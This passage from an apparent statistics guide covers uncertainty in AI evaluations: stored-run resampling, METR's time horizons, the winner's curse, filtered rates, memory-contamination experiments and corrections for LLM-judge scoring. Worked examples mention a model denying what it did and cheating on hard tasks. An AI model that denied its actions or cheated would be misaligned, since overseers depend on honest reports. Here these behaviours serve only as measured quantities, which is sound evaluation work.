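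Adding scenarios does not solve this, because with N runs in each scenario, the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N. When k is greater than N, the chance of at least one case in k attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to p^k. With one run per scenario and an average rate of exactly 15%, the chance of at least one case in two attempts at the same scenario could be anything from 15%, if every scenario always or never provokes the behaviour, to 28%, if all scenarios have the same rate.

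An evaluator can extrapolate further only by assuming a shape for the distribution of rates, such as a beta distribution. On this problem, Milletarì and Kundu cite a 2026 paper by Pahan Dewasurendra whose title begins "Extrapolation is an assumption". The assumed shape matters most for rates near zero, which are also the rates a few runs measure worst.

The difficulty is smaller for new scenarios, because the chance of at least one case in k of them depends only on the average rate. The transformed interval therefore remains valid for any k, provided the new scenarios come independently from the same population.

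### Drawing stored runs without replacement

Many evaluations examine how a result changes with the number of runs. Generating new runs for every size would be expensive, so researchers store R runs and repeatedly draw K of them. If they do not put runs back, the variance of the mean between draws is

(s²/K) × (1 − K/R),

where s² is the sample variance of the pool. The mean of K fresh runs has a variance of about s²/K. The spread between draws is therefore too small by a factor of √(1 − K/R).

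With a pool of ten runs, the spread is 95% of the correct size for K = 1, 89% for K = 2, 71% for K = 5 and 45% for K = 8. At K = 10, every draw contains the same ten runs, so the spread is zero and the result looks perfectly certain. Taking a million draws instead of a thousand does not correct the spread.

The law of total variance accounts for the missing part. Different pools of R runs have means that vary with a variance of σ²/R, where σ² is the true variance of one run, and no amount of drawing from one pool can reveal it. Adding it to the average variance between draws gives the correct total:

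(σ²/K) × (1 − K/R) + σ²/R = σ²/K.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used this kind of protocol in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They stored ten answers to each question from each of three models. They then drew K answers per question without replacement and calculated a confidence score from how far the answers agreed and how confident the model said it was. They judged the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. They repeated the draw many times and reported the average AUROC and its spread between draws.

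Del and colleagues describe the draws as plausible stand-ins for running the models again. That description is nearly accurate for K = 2 but not for K = 8, the largest size in their main results. The factor of 45% is only a guide because AUROC is not a mean. The standard deviations they report shrink less steeply than the formula predicts. For example, on the combined set of 60 competition math problems, the standard deviation for the models' stated confidence fell from 7.6 points at K = 1 to 5.5 at K = 8.

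The main finding concerns K = 2, where the problem is small. In mathematics, combining agreement with stated confidence over two answers gave an AUROC of 84.2, compared with 71.3 for the stated confidence in a single answer. Every draw uses the same questions, so the draws leave out variation between questions, which is a more serious omission for a claim about new questions. Resampling the questions would include that variation.

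Drawing with replacement would make the spread more realistic but distort the estimate. With a pool of ten, one pair in ten would be the same answer drawn twice, which would inflate the measured agreement. It is better to draw without replacement for the estimate and calculate its uncertainty another way. For a mean, dividing the spread by √(1 − K/R) corrects it unless K equals R. For other figures, a pool at least ten times as large as K limits the understatement of the spread to roughly 5%.

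### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known figure in AI safety computed from a pool of runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty and does not depend on how long the model works. METR currently uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Each evaluation launches six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

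METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. The probability of success is 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so both horizons depend on the same two fitted numbers. As METR explained in January 2026, a model that improves on the hardest tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the improvement makes the fitted curve shallower.

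The delta method shows why the horizon is so uncertain. At t = h, the curve's slope against the logarithm of time is −β/4, so an error in the success rate produces an error in ln h that is 4/β times as large. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. At that β, an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate around 12 hours changes the horizon by a factor of about two.

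Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the conversion is even more sensitive between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by 26 models. The difficulty of tasks for AI hardly changed within that range and rose steadily elsewhere, so a small gain in success within the range moves the horizon a long way. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

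### What the published interval includes

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit. The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the long end of the curve.

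Most of this uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, differences between tasks would account for 92% of the variance with six runs per task. A hundred runs per task would narrow the interval only slightly.

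The bootstrap holds the form of the curve and the human times fixed. In a March 2026 note, METR examined the effect of changing them, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fit, a penalty on β that made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows the effect of further changes.

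| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope β for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting every short task as a success lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by three hours, even though it improves the model's record. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks.

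A single slope for all models gave the best predictions when METR held out whole task families, so it is better supported than the published fit. The noise correction is much less certain. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. It then added more noise of this kind, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

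*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. All the alternatives in the table fall in the lower part of that interval. If the changes only added random noise, some of them should have raised the estimate. Accepting METR's corrections therefore means lowering the estimate as well as allowing for the width of the interval.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons. ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, or about 30% more variance. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the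 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### The few tasks behind the estimate

A criticism from late 2025 was that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took humans between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons that year. For a success rate of 50%, 14 independent tasks give a standard error of 13 percentage points. The logistic fit also uses the shorter and longer tasks, but only by assuming a shape for the curve.

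The March results support this criticism. Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while other models' 50% horizons generally changed by no more than 10%. METR attributed the drop for Opus 4.6 almost entirely to five long machine-learning research tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

METR had already conceded much of the point in its January note, writing of the interval for Opus 4.5, "we mean those error bars". The note's author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw no point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR also agrees in the note that the suite lacks tasks longer than two hours. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, it adds, so a systematic mistake in estimating them could distort estimates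 of how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and the new horizons generally lay within the old intervals. The two suites share many tasks, and therefore some of the same chance error, which weakens this support for the old intervals. By February, METR described the larger suite as nearly saturated too. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That model was still the last point on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data in October. The title of METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to call these capabilities harder to measure.

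Estimating horizons at higher reliability would also take more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, in line with the 299 trials without a failure needed to support a failure rate below 1%. Even then, if scoring errors made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than you would infer from their separate intervals, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A pool with unusually easy long tasks raises every model's estimated horizon, so some of the error cancels when two models are compared. METR's published intervals do not reflect this because METR resamples the tasks independently for each model. A bootstrap could capture the added precision by drawing the same tasks for both models and recomputing the ratio of their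 horizons each time.

METR's strongest claim is about the trend, which it estimated at one doubling every six to seven months. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. A twofold error at one end of that range changes the number of doublings by one, and so changes the doubling time by about 8%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

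The same error matters much more over a short period. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the figure rose from about 5 hours to 12, only a little more than one doubling. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

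## What changes when an experiment selects from its starting pool or builds on it?

Researchers often use a first batch of runs to decide what to do next. They report the prompt with the highest rate, score only the runs that pass a filter, or let an agent continue from a random start. An interval formula that doesn't account for these steps can be badly wrong even when every run is independent.

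### The highest of fifty observed rates

Suppose a red team writes 50 prompts and runs each one 10 times, and every prompt has the same true rate of 20%. Let F(m) be the probability that one prompt shows the behaviour in at most m of its ten runs. All 50 prompts stay at or below m with probability F(m)^50, so the average of the highest count is

Σ [1 − F(m)^50], summed over m from 0 to 9, = 5.13.

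The highest observed rate therefore averages 51%, although no prompt has a true rate above 20%. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that researchers are most likely to pick a candidate when its result is unusually high.

The winner's own interval doesn't reveal the problem. Most often the winner has 5 cases in 10 runs, and the Wilson interval for that count is 24% to 76%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 96.7% of the time for a prompt chosen in advance, but only 19% of the time (0.967^50) for the winner, because none of the 50 prompts can reach five cases. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the winner's true rate only 73% of the time, because its coverage guarantee applies to a prompt chosen without looking at its results.

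Reporting every prompt above a threshold has a similar effect. If the team publishes only the prompts with at least 4 cases in 10 runs, about six of the 50 will qualify, with an average observed rate of 43%. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) calls this the file-drawer problem, named for the unpublished results left in a drawer.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the overstatement. In the notation of the earlier section on scenarios, B is the variance of the true rates across prompts and W/N is the average variance due to having only N runs of each. If both kinds of variation are normal, the best of K prompts overstates its true rate on average by

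(1 − h) × √(B + W/N) × κ, where h = B/(B + W/N).

Here h is the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal variables. κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. With 50 prompts that all have the same true rate, h is zero and the formula gives an overstatement of 28 percentage points, a little below the exact 31 because binomial counts are skewed. Running each prompt four times as often would halve the overstatement.

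### Fresh trials, splitting and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to run the winning prompt again and compute the interval from the new runs alone. If finding the winner took 500 runs, 40 more add only 8%. If 8 of those 40 show the behaviour, the Wilson interval is 10% to 35%. Including the original ten runs would bring back part of the bias, because the combined rate would average 26%.

A team that can't do new runs can split the old ones, using five runs of each prompt to pick the worst prompt and that prompt's other five runs to estimate its rate. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. For example, one case in five runs gives an interval of 4% to 62%. Picking from half the data also makes the team more likely to choose a prompt that isn't the worst.

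Shrinkage uses all the runs and, like the hierarchical models described earlier, pulls each observed rate towards the overall average, keeping a share h of its distance from that average. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 20%, and each prompt has 10 runs, then B is 0.010, W/N is 0.015 and h is 0.4. The estimated rate for a prompt with 6 cases in 10 runs is then 20% + 0.4 × (60% − 20%), or 36%.

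If the assumed distribution of true rates is right, the shrunken estimate needs no further correction for selection. But h has to be estimated from the same data. Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was on average 5.0 percentage points too high, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points. Estimates of h from a single run were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

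Researchers can also keep the winner's own data and widen its interval. If every prompt gets a 99.9% Clopper-Pearson interval, there is at least a 95% chance that all 50 intervals contain their true rates, including the winner's. For 5 cases in 10 runs, however, this interval is 8% to 92%. More refined methods compute the interval conditional on this candidate having won, but according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), such intervals can become infinitely long when the best candidates are close. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtains shorter intervals by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. For most small experiments, fresh runs are easier to carry out and explain.

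### Selecting again and again on the same items

Selection inflates scores more when it happens in rounds. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, models wrote four new versions of their instructions in each round, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a set of test items that stayed the same throughout. The final version's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

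Accepting only apparent improvements adds its own bias, even with a single candidate per round. Suppose a change really lowers performance by one standard error of the measurement. The loop accepts it only if the measurement error in its favour exceeds one standard error. Among accepted changes of this kind, that error averages 1.53 standard errors, so on average they look like improvements of about half a standard error.

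Fresh items help here too, though scores on them still have sampling error. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items never used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of error in self-improvement loops: picking the best candidate within a round, testing in many rounds, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same items. Corrections for multiple comparisons handle the first two. The third is harder to handle because later candidates depend on chance features of the test items. An automated red-teaming system that rewrites its prompts after each test on a fixed set of scenarios has the same problem.

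One solution is to give the program that writes candidates only the identity of each round's winner, if any, and not the scores. After p accepted changes in t − 1 rounds with K candidates each, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history determines the next candidates without further use of the test items, so a correction that covers every possible history is valid.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a language model that modified a land-cover classifier over 200 rounds, with 30 repetitions. With 2,000 test items, accepting the best of eight candidates whenever it scored higher let through 75 false improvements, about 19% of all accepted changes. The new method accepted none and reached almost the same final accuracy. A plain Bonferroni correction also accepted none, so the experiment gives little evidence that the third source of error mattered in practice. But Bonferroni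 rejected most real improvements, so accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the new method.

### Rates with a random denominator

Filtering is a milder form of selection. In the 20-run example, the behaviour occurred in 3 runs. Suppose the researcher reads those transcripts and finds that in two of them the model later denied what it had done. The rate of denial is 2 of 3, or 67%, but the researcher didn't set the denominator of 3 in advance. Another 20 runs could have produced one case, or none, and with none the rate would be undefined.

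An interval for the second rate is still valid when its denominator is random. Given that three runs passed the filter, the number of denials is binomial with n = 3, so the Wilson interval of 21% to 94% is as good as it would be for three planned runs. McNemar's test, in the section on comparisons, works the same way, with the number of disagreements as its denominator.

Planning is harder because the variance of the second rate depends on the average of 1/m, where m is the number of cases. Twenty runs at a true rate of 15% produce three cases on average. Among experiments with at least one case, the average of 1/m is 0.43 instead of 0.33, so the variance is 28% larger than with three guaranteed cases.

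Researchers often need the product of the two rates, which here is the probability that a run shows the behaviour and the model then denies it. Let a be the rate of the behaviour and b the rate of denial among runs that show it. If both come from the same n runs, the variance of the estimated product is

b² × a(1 − a)/n + a × b(1 − b)/n = ab(1 − ab)/n.

The first term comes from the number of runs that pass the filter, and the second from the outcomes among those runs. They add up to the plain Bernoulli variance because the product of the two rates is 2 of 20. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the Wilson interval is 3% to 30%. Treating the 15% pass rate as exactly known would give a standard error of only 4.1 points, because it would leave out the first term, which is 63% of the variance.

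When the two rates come from separate, independent experiments, the variance of the product is

b² × Var(â) + a² × Var(b̂) + Var(â) × Var(b̂),

where â and b̂ are the two observed rates. Suppose the researcher estimates the rate of denial from 18 other cases, 12 of which include a denial. The rate is still 67%, and the standard error of the product falls to 5.6 points. The 20 original runs now contribute 89% of the variance, so reading more transcripts of known cases would hardly help.

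Filters can also distort a comparison between conditions. If a model finishes 50 runs on easy tasks, where it never cheats, and 50 on hard tasks, where it cheats 40% of the time, its overall cheating rate is 20%. A deadline that stops half of the hard runs at random leaves 75 finished runs, 10 of which include cheating. The rate drops to 13%, even though the model is just as inclined to cheat on each kind of task. Publishing the number of runs that entered and left each stage lets readers spot this.

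### Growth from a random start

Some experiments build on their starting pool instead of choosing from it. For example, an agent's early notes influence its later ones, and a model may learn from text that an earlier model wrote. The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of such growth. Suppose the urn starts with 10 records, each false with probability 0.5. At each step, one record is drawn at random and returned along with a copy of it.

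Let f be the share of false records when there are n records. The next record is false with probability f, so the expected share stays the same, and one step adds a variance of f(1 − f)/(n + 1)². As a result, the average value of f(1 − f) shrinks at each step by a factor of 1 − 1/(n + 1)². Starting from 10 records, the product of all these factors is

(1 − 1/11²)(1 − 1/12²)(1 − 1/13²)… = 10/11.

If the starting share is f₀, the long-run share therefore has mean f₀ and variance f₀(1 − f₀)/11. Half of this variance arises while the urn grows from 10 records to 20, because each new record changes the share less than the one before.

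The starting share is itself random, with a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025. By the total-variance rule from the previous section, the long-run share has a variance of

0.025 + (0.25 − 0.025)/11 = 0.025 + 0.0205 = 0.0455.

Its standard deviation is 0.21, and 55% of the variance comes from the initial draw.

Suppose a researcher draws one starting set, which happens to have 7 false records, and grows it 100 separate times. The long-run shares average about 70%, with an apparent standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 67% to 73%. The true average over all possible starts is 50%. A start at least this uneven, in either direction, occurs 34% of the time. More continuations would only narrow the interval around 70%.

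The table compares three ways to allocate 100 continuations. The last column shows the typical standard error a researcher would get by treating all 100 as independent.

| Starts | Continuations of each | True standard error | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

### An agent that writes its own memory

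Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran a similar process with language models. An agent started with a store of 10 records about a figure for an invented company. In the main condition, nine of these records gave a false value that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight records drawn at random from the store, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store as a new record. Nothing was deleted. The seed determined the company and the false value, and five models ran on each seed.

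Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. In 220 runs with 44 seeds, the final share of false records was at most 31% in 39 runs, at least 51% in 173, and in between in 8. The mean was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within 10 percentage points of it. In a smaller test, one model started with a single false record in ten. Half of its 20 runs ended with mostly true records and half with mostly false ones, and no run ended near the mean of 46%. A mean describes such results poorly. The proportion of runs that end mostly false is more informative, and the interval methods for proportions apply to it.

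The two extremes come from how the models respond to the records they read. In a Pólya urn, the chance of adding a false record equals the share of false records. Google's gemma-3-27b instead repeated the false value only 10% of the time when six of the eight records it received were false, but 93% of the time with seven and always with eight. A store that drifts towards either extreme therefore tends to keep moving in that direction. Two of this model's runs each began with seven false records out of eight. The store ended 7% false in the run where the model wrote the true value at the first step, and 99% false in the run where it wrote the false value.

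Chen and colleagues first ran this condition with only three seeds. Seven of the 15 runs ended mostly false, giving a Wilson interval of 25% to 70%. With 44 new seeds, 79% of runs ended mostly false, well above that interval. The five models shared each seed, so the 15 runs were far from independent.

Three seeds were also too few to reveal this dependence. In a related condition, where the first 45 steps added true records, differences between seeds accounted for 2% of the variance with three seeds and 69% with nine. All five models ended with mostly false stores on four of the nine seeds and mostly true stores on the other five. Three seeds picked at random from these nine would all come from the same group one time in six, which would make the seed seem not to matter.

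With a correlation of 0.69 between models on the same seed, the design effect (the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance) is 1 + 4 × 0.69, or about 3.75. The 45 runs were therefore equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and accounting for the dependence raises the standard error of the average from 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adding more models would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited number on nine seeds would be equivalent to only about 13 independent runs. If the same design effect held in the main condition, its first 15 runs would be equivalent to four independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 47% in four runs would then be 13% to 83%, which includes the later result.

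The correction is much smaller for differences between conditions. Chen and colleagues also compared adding true records early with adding them late, using the same 44 seeds for both. The design effect was 3.56 to 3.66 for the average in one condition but 1.14 to 1.47 for the difference between the two, because most of the seed's effect cancels, as in the paired comparisons described earlier.

Rankings of the models were less stable. With three seeds, models that copied false records more often in the first few steps also more often ended with mostly false stores, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98. With 44 seeds, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.80, depending on how many early steps were counted, and was never statistically significant. A proportion from three seeds can have a standard error of 29 percentage points. The early copying rate and the share of stores that ended mostly false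 also came from the same runs, so a model that happened to copy falsehoods early would tend to score high on both. With the larger sample, the gap between the highest and lowest early copying rates shrank from 33 percentage points to 6, leaving little difference between the models to rank.

### Resampling the whole procedure

Formulas exist for the urn and for a product of two rates, but most multi-step experiments need the bootstrap. Each resample has to include everything that would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Let D be the starting pool, s(D) every choice made after seeing it, such as the winning prompt or a fitted curve, and T(D, s(D)) the published figure. A new experiment would produce a new pool D\* and new choices, so its result would be T(D\*, s(D\*)). A bootstrap that keeps the original choices computes T(D\*, s(D)), which leaves out all the variation that comes from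 choosing.

Each bootstrap replicate should therefore repeat every step:

1. Draw the independent units, such as seeds or scenarios, with replacement, and keep everything that belongs to each.
2. Apply the same filters and selection rules to the new sample.
3. Fit any curves or models again.
4. Rerun any simulation or growth process with new random numbers, and record the final figure.

When the urn starts with 7 false records out of 10, repeatedly growing it from those same records gives a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points. If each replicate first draws ten records with replacement from the original ten and then grows them, the standard deviation is 19.5 points, close to the true 21.3, but the replicates still centre on 70%.

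Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed this rule when they tested how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. Some of their methods had to be fitted to 300 recorded runs. They refitted these methods in every replicate, because resampling only the finished predictions would have left out the variation from fitting. They also kept all copies of a run in the same half of the data, so that no method was tested on a run it had been fitted to.

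Methods refitted on a resample have less to learn from than in the real analysis, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, stated confidence beat a fitted baseline by 0.029 in the full data but by an average of 0.045 across the resamples. They note that the resulting intervals may be slightly too wide.

Filtering can leave a resample with no runs from which to compute a rate. In the 20-run example, 3.9% of resamples contain no run with the behaviour, so their rate of denial is undefined. Software that silently drops these resamples hides the chance that the experiment would have produced no rate.

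### Where complete resampling still fails

Repeating every step doesn't help when there are too few units to resample. Chen and colleagues used their first three seeds to measure how often each model repeated a falsehood, given the number of false records it read. They then used these curves to simulate 4,000 runs per model. For gemma-3-27b, the simulation predicted that about 8% of runs would end mostly false, but with 44 new seeds 68% did. Resampling the three seeds and measuring the curve again each time gave 95% intervals of 0% to 15% for this model and 0% to 97% for Microsoft's phi-4. The phi-4 interval is wide enough to show how uncertain an estimate from three seeds is, but the gemma-3-27b interval is far too narrow. The intervals missed the later result for two of the five models.

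The bootstrap handles a maximum poorly even in large samples. As the section on the bootstrap showed, no resample can exceed the highest observed value. The winner's curse also involves a maximum, since the winner is the prompt with the highest observed rate. One way to estimate the overstatement is to resample the runs of all 50 prompts, pick a new winner in each replicate, and average how far its resampled rate exceeds the same prompt's original observed rate. This estimate can be too low because the bootstrap treats chance differences between the observed rates as real, and so counts part of the new winner's lead as real rather than as overstatement. With equal true rates and approximately normal errors, the method finds only 1/√2, or 71%, of the overstatement.

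Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reduce this error by drawing only m of the N test items in each resample. When m is well below N, the resampling noise is large compared with the chance gaps in the original data. They then multiply the average excess by √(m/N) to return to the scale of the full sample. If the true rates are equal, then under the normal approximation this recovers a share of 1/√(1 + m/N) of the overstatement, which approaches 100% as m/N shrinks.

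On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks and results for 173 AI systems, the method lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. With m set to 268, the approximation implies that the method removes about 81% of the overstatement. In a simulation of this leaderboard, it removed 85%, reducing the average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 percentage points.

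Xu and colleagues also checked the method on real data from 14 tests by ranking systems on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But it relies on hundreds of tasks. With ten runs per prompt, m cannot be both large enough for a stable rate and much smaller than N.

Resampling also requires a rule that a computer can repeat. If a researcher read some transcripts, dropped two scenarios that seemed uninteresting and reworded a third, a program can't repeat those choices on 10,000 resamples. The researcher can still keep the final scenarios and scoring rule unchanged, run new trials, and compute the interval from the new trials alone.

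## How much uncertainty does a small hand-labelled set add to a rate scored by a model?

The earlier calculations treated every score of 0 or 1 as correct. In many safety experiments, however, a language model scores the transcripts and people check only a few dozen of them. Researchers use these human labels to correct the rate for the model's scoring mistakes. The labels are a second sample, so their sampling error carries into the corrected rate.

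Suppose a scoring model flags 20 of 200 runs as showing the behaviour. In a separate set labelled by hand, 40 runs show the behaviour and 40 don't. The scorer flags 36 of the runs that show it and 2 of those that don't. Ignoring the scorer's mistakes gives an estimated rate of 10%, with a Wilson interval of 6.6% to 14.9%. Correcting for them lowers the estimate to 5.9% and makes a true rate of zero plausible.

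### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A scorer's sensitivity, Se, is the share of bad runs that it flags, here 36/40 or 90%. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of good runs that it leaves unflagged, here 38/40 or 95%. If the true rate is p, the expected flagged rate f is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

f = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

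p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Nearly half of the 20 flags are probably false alarms, because 5% of about 188 good runs is 9.4.

This scorer overstates true rates below a third and understates those above. Rare behaviours tend to look more common than they are, because there are many good runs to flag by mistake. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, the scorer flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* therefore presents its uncorrected rates as upper bounds. With these error rates, the uncorrected rate is an upper bound on average when the true rate is below about 89%.

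### Most of the variance comes from the labels

The delta method gives the variance of the corrected rate. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it has one term for each of the three estimated proportions:

Var = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J².

Here n is the number of scored runs, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled good and bad runs, and J = Se + Sp − 1. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags good and bad runs equally often. Dividing by J² magnifies every error when the scorer is poor.

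The standard error in the example is 4.6 percentage points. The labelled set contributes 70% of the variance, almost all of it through the specificity, whose estimate depends on just two false alarms. Scoring 2,000 runs instead of 200 would lower the standard error only to 3.9 points, and scoring unlimited runs would lower it to 3.8. Labelling 40 more good runs would lower it to 3.7 points.

A symmetric 95% interval runs from −3.1% to 14.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds imaginary successes and failures to all three proportions and cuts off impossible values. In this example, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 14.0%. It includes zero because the labels can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would explain all 20 flags.

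The bootstrap can also account for sampling error in both the model-scored set and the hand-labelled set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the 82 reviewed papers and drew a new sensitivity, based on 61 correct answers out of 70, and a new specificity, based on 91 out of 94.

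With very few labels, the correction can give a rate below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails when the scorer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the scorer found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so the corrected rate could only be zero or negative.

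### Prediction-powered inference

The 80 labelled runs in the example can't be a random sample of the experiment, because at a rate of 5.9% only about five of them would be bad. If the researcher labels a random sample instead, they can use a simpler correction called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It estimates the scorer's average error on the labelled runs and subtracts it from the flagged rate.

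Suppose people label 80 further runs, chosen at random, and find 5 bad ones. The scorer flags 4 of those 5 and also 4 good runs, so its average error is (8 − 5)/80, or 3.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from the flagged rate of 10% gives a corrected rate of 6.25%. The variance of the corrected rate is the variance of the flagged rate plus the variance of the average error.

The human labels alone also give 5/80 = 6.25%, with a smaller standard error. A tuned version of the method therefore starts from the human rate and gives the scorer only partial weight:

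corrected rate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the scored runs − flagged rate in the labelled runs).

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight in this example is about 0.35. All four methods below give the same estimate, 6.25%, because the scorer flags 10% of both sets, but their precision differs.

| Method, with 200 scored runs and 80 random labels | Standard error |
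|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the scorer is perfect. They also tested the methods on sets of 414 to 494 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of each set as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned method. But the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the plain formula, so scorers this weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46) added no precision.

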